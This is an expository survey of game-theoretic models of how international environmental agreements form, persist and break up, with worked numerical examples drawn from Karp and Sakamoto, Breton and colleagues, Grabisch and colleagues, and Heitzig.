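*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) assumes that countries cannot commit for more than one period. At the start of each period, every country can accept the existing coalition or reopen the talks, and a single objection dissolves the coalition. The countries then negotiate a new one immediately, so there is no costly period without an agreement.

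More than one coalition can be stable in these talks, and the countries don't know which will form. They share a belief about the probabilities, which must be positive for every stable coalition and zero for all others.

One of their examples again has Harstad's payoffs. Suppose that there are ten countries, δ is 0.9, and new talks produce the grand coalition with probability p and a random coalition of three otherwise. The grand coalition lasts, so it is worth 405 to each country. The coalition of three gives the average country 4.8 and then breaks up, because its members would rather try again. The value of new talks, R, is therefore

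R = p·405 + (1 − p)·(4.8 + 0.9·R).

For the grand coalition to form, two conditions must hold:

- If one country stays out, the other nine must prefer new talks in the next period to continuing without it. Continuing is worth 320, so R must be above 320.
- The tenth country must prefer joining to staying out for one period and then facing new talks. This requires 405 ≥ 72 + 0.9·R, so R can be at most 370.

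Solving for p gives a range of about 24 to 48 per cent. If success is less likely than that, the nine will settle for an agreement among themselves, and the tenth country can keep free riding. If it is more likely, a country can free ride for a period and be fairly confident that the next talks will succeed. Karp and Sakamoto call a belief within this range "sober optimism". At these probabilities, reaching the grand coalition takes two to four rounds on average.

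In the published version, Karp and Sakamoto (2021) describe the large coalition as an absorbing state that countries reach after a random series of short-lived, ineffective coalitions.

The lasting coalition doesn't have to include everyone. The table gives the range of beliefs that can support each size in the ten-country example.

| Size of the lasting coalition | Chance that new talks produce it |
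|---|---|
| 5 | up to 4% |
| 6 | 3–8% |
| 7 | 6–12% |
| 8 | 9–18% |
| 9 | 15–27% |
| 10 | 24–48% |

Each row is a separate equilibrium, and Karp and Sakamoto prove that the talks can produce at most two coalition sizes in each. The payoffs alone don't determine which row applies. If countries believe that eight is the most they can achieve, eight members will keep their agreement without finding out whether ten was possible.

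However, the completely pessimistic belief that new talks would always produce a coalition of three cannot be correct in this example. If everyone held it, R would be 48, but five countries that formed a coalition would each get 80 by keeping it, so they would keep it. Countries can go on forming and abandoning coalitions of three forever only if δ is below about 0.56.

Karp and Sakamoto give two reasons to expect the largest coalition. In their examples, it is better for the countries, and the widest range of beliefs supports it, so an event such as an election is less likely to push the shared belief outside that range.

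### More damage, more cooperation

Another of their examples reverses the usual relation between damage and the size of a coalition. Each country gains up to 1 by polluting, and a full unit of pollution costs every country c. In the one-period game, the stable coalition is the smallest one with at least 1/c members, so it shrinks as damage rises. In the dynamic game, a country that leaves a large coalition gains 1 − c for one period, before the others reopen the talks. Large coalitions are possible if

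δ > 1 − c.

In Karp and Sakamoto's example, the more harmful pollution is, the less patient countries need to be. De Zeeuw, however, found that large coalitions are possible only when damage is relatively unimportant. One likely reason for the difference is that a member in Karp and Sakamoto's example can never cut more than one unit, so greater damage cannot make the treaty more demanding, whereas it did in the five-country example.

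Their results also apply to a stock of pollution if each unit does the same harm however large the stock is. If each unit does more harm when the stock is larger, the value of reopening the talks may change as pollution accumulates, and a belief that supports cooperation today may not support it later.

### Who gains from the reaction

A country is deterred from leaving only if it believes the others will react as predicted. The table shows what the remaining members get per period in the ten-country example, where δ is 0.9 in the cases in which the future matters.

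| Model | Members left after one exit | If they carry on | If they react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsighted stability | 7 | 18 each | 20 for the two that leave, 8 for the five that stay |
| Kováč and Schmidt | 9 | 32 each | 36.45 each |
| Karp and Sakamoto | 9 | 32 each | between 32 and 37 each, on average |

Under farsighted stability, each further exit benefits the country that makes it, so no country has to hurt itself to punish the first leaver. But the seven remaining members get 126 in total if they stay together and only 80 if two of them leave. With a suitable division of the 126, all seven would gain by agreeing to stay. A country that expected them to reach such an agreement would leave the coalition of eight.

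In Kováč and Schmidt's model, the nine countries all gain by waiting if the tenth joins in the next round. They would still wait if they expected the tenth to take two rounds to join, but not three. As in Battaglini and Harstad's model, they have to ignore the tenth country's past absences when they predict what it will do next.

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, the nine also reopen the talks for their own benefit. But if the talks produce a coalition of three, it's not obvious why the countries would stop there, since all ten would be better off moving to the grand coalition at once. If they never stopped at three, p would be 1, and a country could leave for one period and be sure of returning to full cooperation. As in the repeated game, the country would do better this way than by staying, so the grand coalition would no longer be stable.

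Karp and Sakamoto reply that it is hard to move from a small coalition to a large one because each outsider would rather wait for other outsiders to join. They compare this to the 2000 climate talks in The Hague, where countries waited so long for one another to give way that they had little time left even to understand the final proposals. But they accept that this reply fails when the larger coalition includes everyone, since there is no other outsider to wait for. Their argument is therefore more convincing for a coalition of eight or nine than for the grand coalition.

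### How countries come to expect the same thing

Farsighted countries can work out from the payoffs where a chain of exits will stop. Each must believe that the others are making the same calculation, but they don't need to agree on a forecast. They can't use this calculation to predict whether a coalition of three, five or eight will form in the first place.

Kováč and Schmidt suggest that reputation may determine which countries join. In their example, others might expect Germany to join even a small coalition, and India to join only a very large one. Where countries have no such reputations, the lottery decides who joins, but they all have to accept its result.

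In Karp and Sakamoto's model, the shared belief comes from the political climate and from conversations before the formal negotiations, and it stays the same however often the talks fail. They defend assuming a constant belief as neutral, since a failure could make success seem either more or less likely next time. But only a limited range of beliefs can sustain the grand coalition. If countries began with a 30 per cent chance of reaching it and became more pessimistic after each failure, their estimate could soon fall below 24 per cent. Nine countries would then be willing to continue without the tenth, and the tenth would no longer have a reason to join.

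## Membership that changes one country at a time

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, a single objection dissolves the coalition, and the next coalition may be much larger or smaller. Other models let one coalition grow or shrink in small steps and give a rule for each step. Countries in these models need little foresight because they react mainly to what members and outsiders get now.

### Copying the countries that do better

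In *Dynamic Models for International Environmental Agreements*, Breton, Sbragia and Zaccour (2008) use two equations to model a treaty. One describes how the stock of pollution changes from period to period, and the other describes how the share of countries that are members changes. All countries consider how pollution will develop when they choose their emissions. The final version of the paper appeared in 2010 as *A Dynamic Model for International Environmental Agreements*.

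Economists call the second equation a replicator equation. Let s be the share of countries that are members, M a member's current payoff and O an outsider's. In its standard form, next period's share is

s′ = s·M / [s·M + (1 − s)·O].

The denominator is the average payoff of all countries, so the share of members grows if they do better than outsiders and shrinks if they do worse. If 40 per cent of countries are members, and members get 18.5 while outsiders get 16, the average is 17 and the share rises to 0.4·18.5/17, or 43.5 per cent. This formula works only if payoffs are positive.

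The equation assumes that countries copy success. *An Evolutionary Game Approach in International Environmental Agreements with R&D Investment* (Biancardi and Villani, 2019) describes the countries in a similar model as boundedly rational, meaning that they adopt whichever status is more rewarding without working out all the consequences.

Countries that copy the better-off group miss consequences such as the effect of their own move. They compare members with outsiders at the current coalition size, the comparison that d'Aspremont and his co-authors thought incomplete. In Harstad's one-period game, for example, outsiders do better than members whenever there are at least two members. Copying alone would therefore end all cooperation, even in a coalition of two, where each member would lose by leaving.

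### Punishing outsiders

In the model of Breton and colleagues, members can punish outsiders at a cost to themselves. Bischi, Lamantia and Sbragia used the same combination of copying and sanctions in a model of fishing. Breton and colleagues find that a stable agreement may include some or all countries, or may not exist. Where more than one outcome is possible, the initial number of members and level of pollution determine which one occurs. Chen and Liu (2017) report in *An Evolutionary Approach to International Environmental Agreements with Full Participation* that the numerical results include cases where a treaty with no members is possible, as is one with some or all countries.

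Adding sanctions to Harstad's ten-country game produces all three outcomes. Suppose each member sanctions every outsider, and each sanction lowers that member's own payoff by 1. The table shows where copying leads for sanctions of different sizes, treating the share of members as a continuous number, as the replicator equation does.

| Harm to an outsider from each sanction | Where membership ends |
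|---|---|
| 2 | nobody |
| 4 | nobody if it starts below 26%, otherwise 74% |
| 6 | nobody if it starts below 15%, otherwise everyone |

A small coalition fails because few members have to punish many outsiders. As the coalition grows, each outsider faces more sanctions and each member has fewer to impose. But the advantage of free riding grows faster than the sanctions, so with a sanction of 4, membership stops at 74 per cent. In a grand coalition there is nobody to punish, so the threat places no burden on members.

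A slightly weaker sanction can end the treaty. As the sanction falls from 4 to about 3.36, the share of members falls gradually from 74 to 44 per cent, but with any weaker sanction it drops to zero. Lamantia (2018), in *Emergence of competition and cooperation in an evolutionary resource war model*, finds similar thresholds in a fishing game, where crossing them can sharply reduce the fish stock and the players' welfare. Full cooperation in that game also needs a critical mass of cooperators at the start.

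The example suggests one way the initial level of pollution could matter. If a higher stock doubles the harm from each unit, members cut twice as much, and the advantage of staying out rises fourfold. A sanction of 4 is then too weak to sustain any coalition, whatever the initial membership. This would change if the sanctions grew with the harm.

### A treaty that stops growing too soon

Copying can also keep a treaty smaller than both its members and outsiders would want. The next table shows payoffs relative to having no treaty in the ten-country game with a sanction of 4.

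| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 24 | 14 |
| 9 | 31 | 36 | 24 |
| 10 | 40.5 | – | 36 |

With eight members, the outsiders are better off than the members, so membership falls. But a member that leaves gets only 14, because its exit weakens the treaty and the country then faces sanctions. Countries that understood this would stay, and the remaining outsiders would join. The grand coalition passes the usual stability test.

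In *Evolutionary Farsightedness in International Environmental Agreements* (2013), membership still follows a replicator equation and the model again includes a stock of pollution, but countries consider how their decisions affect future membership. This limited foresight makes agreements easier to form and more stable.

It could do so, for example, by leading members to ask for slightly less abatement. With eight members, the coalition does best at that moment if each abates 7 units. If each abates 6.8 instead, a member's payoff falls only from 22.5 to about 22.48, while an outsider's falls from 24 to 22.4. Members are then slightly better off than outsiders, so the treaty grows. Ten members could stay together by abating just under 8 units each instead of 9. Each would then get about 40, compared with about 18 in the treaty that stops at 74 per cent.

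### Does the starting point matter forever?

In Chen and Liu's own model, all countries copy whichever membership status had the higher average payoff in the previous period, but each has a small chance of doing the opposite, by mistake or as an experiment. Enough simultaneous mistakes can start a treaty from nothing or destroy a complete one. In the long run, the starting point doesn't matter, and the outcome is whichever of these two states takes more mistakes to undo.

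Suppose there are ten countries, and when k of them are members, each member gets 5k − 7 and each outsider gets 3k. Members do better than outsiders once there are four of them, so four simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the countries from no treaty to full participation. Reversing this takes seven mistakes, so full participation is the long-run outcome. But if each country has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake in each period, four or more will make one at once only about once in 500,000 periods, so the starting point would still matter for any real treaty.

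Full participation also depends on members benefiting more than outsiders from each additional participant (5 compared with 3 in this example). In most pollution models, members and outsiders benefit equally, and Chen and Liu prove that no agreement lasts when they do.

They cite the climate talks as evidence that countries imitate one another. Canada, Japan and Russia refused new Kyoto commitments in 2010, mainly because the Protocol did not bind the United States and China. But a country that worked out its own interests might also refuse to cut emissions unless the largest polluters cut theirs, so these refusals don't show that the countries were copying one another.

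### One move at a time

Grabisch and colleagues track which countries are members, not just how many as in a replicator equation, and let at most one join or leave at each step. Each country compares its current payoff with what it would get if it alone joined or left, so each step applies the internal and external stability tests. If several countries would gain by moving, each one's probability of moving next is proportional to its gain.

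This is a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current situation. The process stops when it reaches an absorbing state, a coalition that no country wants to join or leave. Grabisch and colleagues show that it may instead cycle. Since each step changes the number of members by one, a cycle takes an even number of steps.

Their example has four countries. Countries 1, 2 and 3 are vulnerable to pollution, while country 4 suffers no damage. If total emissions are E, each vulnerable country loses 0.025·E². A country that emits e gains αe − e²/2, where α is 6, 5, 4 and 3 for countries 1 to 4 respectively. The table gives the payoffs for some coalitions.

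| Coalition | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Members' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 11.569 | 6.069 | 1.569 | 4.500 | its own payoff |
| 1, 2 | 11.779 | 6.279 | 2.557 | 4.500 | 18.058 |
| 1, 4 | 12.094 | 6.594 | 2.094 | 4.219 | 16.313 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12.414 | 6.914 | 2.414 | 4.500 | 21.741 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 12.667 | 7.167 | 3.333 | 3.611 | 23.444 |
| All four | 13.412 | 7.912 | 3.412 | 3.076 | 27.813 |

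If country 1 begins, countries 2 and 3 would each gain 0.210 by joining it, so they are equally likely to join. If country 2 joins, country 3 gets 2.557 outside and would get 2.414 inside, so it stays out. Country 4 has no reason to join, and neither member gains by leaving. Without a cost of leaving, every path in the example ends with two vulnerable countries in the coalition.

### Credit for each move

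Grabisch and colleagues divide a coalition's payoff according to how the coalition formed. A coalition's value is its members' total in the table, or zero if it has no members. Each time a country joins or leaves, it receives credit for the resulting change in that value.

On the path just described, country 1 gets credit for 11.569 and country 2 for the remaining 6.489. If country 2 had joined first, it would get 6.069 and country 1 would get 11.989. Either way, the country that joins second receives the whole gain from cooperation, 0.420.

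A country can also lose credit by leaving. Suppose country 4 begins, countries 1 and 2 join, and country 4 then leaves.

| Move | Change in value | Country that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 begins | +4.500 | 4 |
| 1 joins | +11.813 | 1 |
| 2 joins | +7.131 | 2 |
| 4 leaves | −5.386 | 4 |

The credits add up to 18.058, the value of the final coalition. But country 4 ends with −0.886, so it would have to pay the coalition's two members even after leaving. Grabisch and colleagues rule out any path that gives a country less credit than it could get alone. This rule excludes every path that begins with country 4, unless leaving is costly.

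If nobody has seen which path the countries took, one can average the credits, weighting each path by its probability. Country 1 begins in about 66 per cent of the remaining paths that lead to a coalition of 1 and 2. Its average credit is

0.656·11.569 + 0.344·11.989 = 11.713,

and country 2's is 6.344. The Shapley value would split the gain of 0.420 equally, giving them 11.779 and 6.279. Country 1 gets less here because it is more likely to begin.

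The Shapley value is the special case in which every outsider is equally likely to join next, nobody leaves, and the process continues until all the countries are members. Every order of arrival then counts equally, as it did in Maskin's example.

However, the probabilities for the first move are hard to justify. An empty coalition has a value of zero, so Grabisch and colleagues treat a country's entire payoff as its gain from starting the coalition. Country 4 therefore starts it 19 per cent of the time, even though a coalition of one changes nobody's emissions.

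### A cost of leaving

Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, such as a payment or damage to the country's reputation. If the penalty is high enough, the grand coalition becomes an absorbing state. The results below are for paths that begin with country 4. The middle row follows from their payoffs.

| Cost of leaving | Final members | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | two of countries 1, 2 and 3 | 14.40 |
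| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 12.41 |
| 1.424 or more | all four | 11.25 |

Country 4 makes the treaty more attractive to the others by cutting its emissions for their benefit. At a cost of 1, country 4 leaves once all the others have joined. The others then stay because the cost of leaving would exceed the gain. At a cost of 1.424, country 4 stays too.

If a vulnerable country begins, the coalition stops at two members whether or not leaving has a cost, because the other countries don't want to join. So even with a very high cost of leaving, the grand coalition forms only 19 per cent of the time.

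Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should choose the paths that lead to the grand coalition. On average, these paths give the vulnerable countries credits of 12.938, 7.438 and 2.938, and each gets more than it would if only two countries cooperated. But country 4 has to begin, and its credit of 4.500 is exactly what it would get by staying out. It therefore gains nothing by beginning, and has good reason to stay out if it doubts that the others will pay it.

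The figure of 1.424 also leaves out these payments. It is the gap between country 4's payoff of 3.076 before any payments and the 4.500 it would get outside. On the path where countries 1, 2 and 3 follow country 4 in that order, country 1 ends with 11.813 but could get 13.333 by leaving, if it then made no further payments. Leaving would have to cost at least 1.520 to keep it in. With the average credits, a leaving cost of 0.395 would keep all four in, and with the most suitable division of the total, about 0.30 would be enough.

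### What full foresight would change

In the work of Grabisch and colleagues, a farsighted country checks only that a path leaves it no worse off than acting alone, not whether it could do better by waiting. Suppose country 1 has begun and country 2 may now join. Joining raises country 2's payoff by 0.420, including its credit. But if country 3 joins instead, country 2 gets 7.057 as an outsider, a gain of 0.988. A country with full foresight would wait if it expected country 3 to join. Country 3 has the same reason to wait, so the coalition may form more slowly than the Markov process suggests, or not at all.

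Without a cost of leaving, a larger coalition would not be stable in this example even under the farsighted stability test in *International Environmental Agreements*. If one of the three vulnerable countries left a coalition of three, the other two would stay together, and the country that left would gain 0.143. Foresight affects which countries join and when, but not how many stay.

### No stock of pollution

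In the emissions game of Grabisch and colleagues, damage depends only on current emissions, not on an accumulated stock of pollution. Each coalition's payoffs are therefore the same regardless of when it forms or how long the previous steps took. With a stock, a slow start would leave more pollution for later members to deal with, and the credits would have to become time-consistent payments.

A coalition that is an absorbing state at today's stock might also break up later. In the example, the damage parameter is 0.05 and countries 1 and 2 gain by cooperating. If a growing stock had the same effect as raising the parameter to 0.44, their combined payoff would be −7.92 as a coalition and −7.64 if each acted alone. Both would want to leave, because country 3 would respond to their cuts by emitting more.

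## Agreements that can be merged and cancelled

In the model of Grabisch and colleagues, a single coalition gains or loses one country at a time. Countries can also sign several agreements side by side, merge them into a larger one, or cancel them. Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, developed a general way to analyse such moves when players look ahead. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, uses their approach to study separately whether the grand coalition lasts once it has formed (persistence) and whether it forms at all (arrival).

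### Judging a move by what follows

Konishi and Ray describe a game as a set of states, in each of which every player receives a certain payoff per period. In one state, for example, A and B might have an agreement while C is alone. An agreement binds the players for one period, and then some group may move the game to another state.

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the game moves from state x to state y, and u_i(x) the current payoff of player i. The player's value function is

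V_i(x) = u_i(x) + δ·Σ p(x, y)·V_i(y),

where the sum covers every state that could come next. In equilibrium, a group moves only if each member values the new state at least as highly as the old one, and if no other move open to that group would be better for all of them. If some group could make all its members strictly better off by moving, the game can't stay where it is. The values depend on the probabilities, and the probabilities depend on which moves the players want to make, so in equilibrium everyone's beliefs about the process are correct. Konishi and Ray prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the number of states is finite.

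The process may never settle. In one of their examples, any two of three people can share a room. If 1 and 2 share, 1 gets 1, 2 gets a smaller amount a, and 3 gets nothing. If 2 and 3 share, 2 gets 1 and 3 gets a. If 3 and 1 share, 3 gets 1 and 1 gets a. The person getting the smaller amount can therefore always gain immediately by moving in with the person left out. With δ at 0.9 and a at 0.5, they change roommates every period, forever. If a is 0.8, moving is less attractive, because the person who moves will probably be left out next. By Konishi and Ray's formula, each pair then has only about a 4 per cent chance of breaking up each period.

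A process can also settle in a state that is worse for every player than another they could reach. In another example, two patient players remain in a state with payoffs of 2 and 0, although they could move together to one that gives them 6 and 1. Player 1 refuses because player 2 would then move the game to a state with payoffs of 0 and 2. The same game has a second equilibrium, which cycles through four states and gives each player about 2.25 on average, so a cycle can be better for both players than a stable outcome.

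These results assume that moves depend only on the current state. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, shows that if moves may also depend on the past, there is always an equilibrium that involves no randomness and comes to rest. Heitzig keeps the original assumption.

### Agreements inside agreements

Heitzig takes the structure of agreements from Heitzig and Kornek (2018), in *Bottom-up linking of carbon markets under far-sighted cap coordination and reversibility*. Countries sign agreements to coordinate their emissions, and existing agreements can become parts of larger ones. The players can change the situation in two ways:

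- Merger: separate countries or agreements sign a new agreement that covers them all. Every country it covers must consent.
- Cancellation: the players end an agreement, and every larger agreement that contains it ends too, because one of its signatories no longer exists.

Heitzig considers two rules for cancelling agreements. The first requires the consent of everyone bound by the largest agreement affected, and the second lets any single member of the agreement cancel it.

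The signatories of a new agreement divide their total gain relative to the situation just before they signed. Heitzig and Kornek's simplest example has the same payoffs as Harstad's game with three countries. The table shows each country's payoff per period relative to no agreement, when signatories share the gain equally.

| Agreements in force | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
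| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| All three, signed together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A and B first, then C joins them | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

In the last row, admitting C raises the total from 3 to 6, and each country receives a third of the increase. C ends up with more than the others because it was already doing well as an outsider. All three want a grand coalition to form eventually, but each would like to be the last to join.

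Heitzig allows a move only if it is worth at least as much as continued negotiation to every country whose consent it needs, and no group of those countries has another move available that all its members prefer. Staying put counts as a move that any country can propose for itself. Among the allowed moves, each country's favourite must happen with positive probability. Heitzig derives these requirements from a bargaining game in which a country makes a proposal, others may amend it, and every country whose consent is needed must accept the final version.

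### Why a grand coalition lasts once it has formed

Suppose that δ is 0.9, any single member can cancel, and the three countries would sign together whenever no agreement was in force. If C joined an existing agreement between A and B, A would get 1.5 a period. A could cancel its agreement with B, which would also end the larger one. A would cancel because it would then get nothing for one period and 2 in every period after that, a discounted average of 1.8.

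But for the same reason, A would never have agreed to admit C. Before C joined, A could already cancel its agreement with B and reach the same position.

Heitzig's general proof follows this reasoning. A member of a grand coalition can cancel in two ways:

- It can cancel only the agreement that covers everyone, which returns the countries to the situation just before they signed. Each country could have stayed in that situation, and signed because it preferred the grand coalition.
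- It can cancel a smaller agreement inside the grand coalition. It could have done this before the grand coalition formed, with the same result, so if it preferred that result it would have cancelled instead of signing.

The same comparison rules out both kinds of cancellation at every discount factor. The argument is simpler if cancelling needs everyone's consent. Every country would then have to gain, which is impossible because the grand coalition already produces the largest total.

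The process also can't end at any smaller arrangement, because a merger of everyone would raise the total and give each country part of the increase. (When one member can cancel, the proof also assumes that certain exact ties do not occur.) So either the grand coalition forms and lasts, or the countries form and cancel smaller agreements forever.

### Three cases in which it forms

With three countries, an endless cycle is impossible. Two countries that have an agreement can either admit the third or cancel. To avoid the grand coalition forever, the countries would have to form some pair and then cancel it. Both members must prefer the pair to no agreement when they sign, and at least one must prefer no agreement to the pair when it cancels. No country can hold both preferences, so the three countries eventually form a grand coalition at any discount factor.

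How the players reach the grand coalition can depend on what they expect. In the example above with δ at 0.5, all three sign at once if everyone expects that. If everyone expects C to hold back, A and B sign first. C then gets 2 for one period and 3 afterwards, an average of 2.5, so it has no reason to sign earlier. A and B average only 1 each, but if they refused to sign, they would return to talks in which C still held back. Heitzig and Kornek likewise find that free riding delays the grand coalition and improves the free rider's share, but doesn't prevent full cooperation.

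A low enough discount factor also guarantees arrival for any number of players, provided every agreement benefits its signatories as a group. Cancelling then costs a member something immediately, and the future counts for too little to make up for it. The players only merge, and they need at most n − 1 mergers to include everyone. Heitzig's proof covers discount factors below

c/(2R + c).

Here R is the widest range of payoffs any country could receive, and c is the smaller of the least that a signatory gains from any agreement and a guaranteed minimum gain from a merger of everyone. In the three-country example, R is 3 and c is 0.5, so δ must be below about 0.08. With Harstad's ten countries, δ must be below 0.004. The true threshold may be higher, since the proof allows for the worst case, but we can learn almost nothing about treaties from a condition this strict.

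The third condition is that every player prefers every possible grand coalition, whatever the order of signing, to every smaller arrangement. This guarantees that players reach a grand coalition at any discount factor, provided that no grand coalition would be cancelled, including those that never form. Heitzig can guarantee that none would be cancelled only when cancelling needs everyone's consent.

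The main condition usually fails when there is free riding. For example, each of Harstad's ten countries would rather stay outside a coalition of the other nine than have all ten sign together. Heitzig simulated several hundred cases of two economic models with four players, and the condition failed in all of them. Yet every equilibrium in those simulations ended in a grand coalition, which suggests that the condition is much stricter than necessary. The simulations used an earlier definition of a rational move, but Heitzig has not yet rechecked them.

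### A cycle among four players

Under that earlier definition, Heitzig found an example with δ = 1/2 in which four players never reach a grand coalition. A and B are like one side of a market, and C and D are like the other. C and D make large profits when nobody cooperates. A and B can take those profits by signing an agreement, and C and D can take them back by signing their own. A and B then cancel their agreement, C and D cancel theirs, and the cycle starts again. The table lists payoffs in the order A, B, C, D.

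| Agreements in force | Payoffs per period | Payoffs if all four signed at this point | Next step in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 4, 4, 116, 132 | A and B sign |
| AB | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 124, 124, 4, 4 | C and D sign |
| AB and CD | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 4, 4, 124, 124 | A and B cancel |
| CD | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 64, 64, 56, 72 | C and D cancel |

The total payoff is 256 in a grand coalition and averages 180 in the cycle. But a grand coalition preserves whatever advantage a pair has at the time of signing, so at each point one pair refuses to sign. For example, when no agreement is in force, A would get 4 a period from a grand coalition but an average of 32 from the cycle.

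The earlier definition was weaker because a move had to improve only on the current state, not on continued negotiation, and players could not propose to stay put. The cycle fails under the present definition because, when no agreement is in force, C values the current state at 75.2 and the next one at 38.4. C therefore prefers to wait, and the present definition requires waiting to have positive probability.

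Heitzig proves that no cycle can move to its next state with certainty in every period. As the players go round, the value of the current state to any one player must fall at some step. When that value is highest, the player would rather stay, so the next step cannot be certain. The proof does not rule out players going round forever with random pauses, and Heitzig leaves open whether such a cycle can be an equilibrium. In simulations of a similar cycle, players who made mistakes spent up to 18 per cent of their time in it, but almost none as the mistakes became rare.

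The example in the table nevertheless suggests that a random cycle is possible. In the first three rows, two players propose the next step and the other two propose waiting, so the players wait half the time if each is equally likely to make the next proposal. In the last row, all four want to move on. Under this assumption, these four states meet all of Heitzig's present requirements by the model's equations. For instance, when no agreement is in force, A expects about 54 from continued negotiation and would get 4 from a grand coalition. A full proof would also have to specify what the players would do in the 22 other arrangements short of a grand coalition, none of which forms here. The calculation covers only δ = 1/2.

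### Why frequent talks make arrival harder to prove

The discount factor δ in this model depends on how much the players prefer earlier payoffs, how likely the process is to break down, and how much time passes between opportunities to change the agreements. If countries discount the future at 5 per cent a year and ignore the risk of breakdown, δ is about 0.95 when they meet once a year and 0.996 when they meet every month.

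In the three-country example, delaying a grand coalition by one round reduces the group's value by about 5 per cent with annual meetings and 0.4 per cent with monthly ones. In both cases, the advantage of joining last is 1 per period for as long as the agreement lasts. More frequent meetings therefore reduce the loss from holding out for a better share.

In Kováč and Schmidt's model, patience helped because nine countries were willing to wait for the tenth. Here the country that holds out can also wait. Heitzig has neither proved that the coalition of everyone forms nor found a counterexample for the case where δ is close to one, any single member can cancel, and the players divide current gains. He considers this the most realistic case for treaties. Automated negotiators could meet every few seconds, which would bring δ even closer to one.

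A coalition of everyone may still be likely to form in this case. In Heitzig and Kornek's three-country example, all three countries sign at once when the discount factor δ is high, while two of them sign first when it is low.

### What leaving means

Heitzig defends the rule that one member can cancel an agreement by noting that most treaties, including the Paris Agreement, let any party withdraw. But when a party withdraws, the treaty can continue for the others, as the Kyoto Protocol did without Canada and the Paris Agreement did without the United States.

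The difference affects whether an agreement of all three countries lasts. Suppose all three have signed together and C can withdraw while A and B stay together. C still gets 2 in that period, and it gets 3 in every later period if A and B then readmit it on the usual terms, so C would withdraw. The proof no longer works because C could not have created this situation by itself before signing, since A and B would have had to form their agreement without it. Heitzig leaves individual withdrawal for later work.

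### Transfers, fixed shares and a stock of pollution

The argument for a grand coalition also assumes that countries can pay each other any amount. If nine of Harstad's ten countries have signed, admitting the tenth raises the total from 360 to 405. Sharing the increase equally gives the tenth country 76.5 and each of the others 36.5. Before transfers, each would get 40.5, so the nine must together pay the holdout 36 every period for as long as the agreement lasts.

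Without such payments, the tenth country would lose by joining, so the process could stop before a grand coalition forms. Heitzig notes that a grand coalition doesn't need unlimited transfers to last. Limiting transfers could even help countries reach one in some cases, because the smaller agreements that delay it may also need large transfers.

A fixed rule also sets each country's share when it signs, and the members can't renegotiate that share later. Heitzig calls this the assumption he would relax first. He also studies a different rule, under which signatories divide the long-term gain from an agreement instead of the current gain. If every agreement leaves its signatories, as a group, at least as well off in the long run, the n players never cancel an agreement, and they all join one coalition within n − 1 mergers, whatever the discount factor. But whether agreements meet this condition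 depends on how the players behave afterwards, so the payoffs alone are usually not enough to check it.

Payoffs in this model depend only on which agreements are in force. Heitzig and Kornek suggest that later studies use payoffs that also depend on the path taken. If payoffs depended on a stock of pollution, for example, cancelling an agreement would not return countries to the situation in which they signed it, because the stock would have changed.

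Suppose an agreement between two countries is worth 10 a period to A and 2 to B before transfers, so A pays B 4 and each gains 6. If the stock later changes these amounts to 3 and 9 but the payment stays at 4, A loses 1 a period and would cancel. Recalculating the payment at each stock level, as Germain and colleagues do, would give A a reason to stay.
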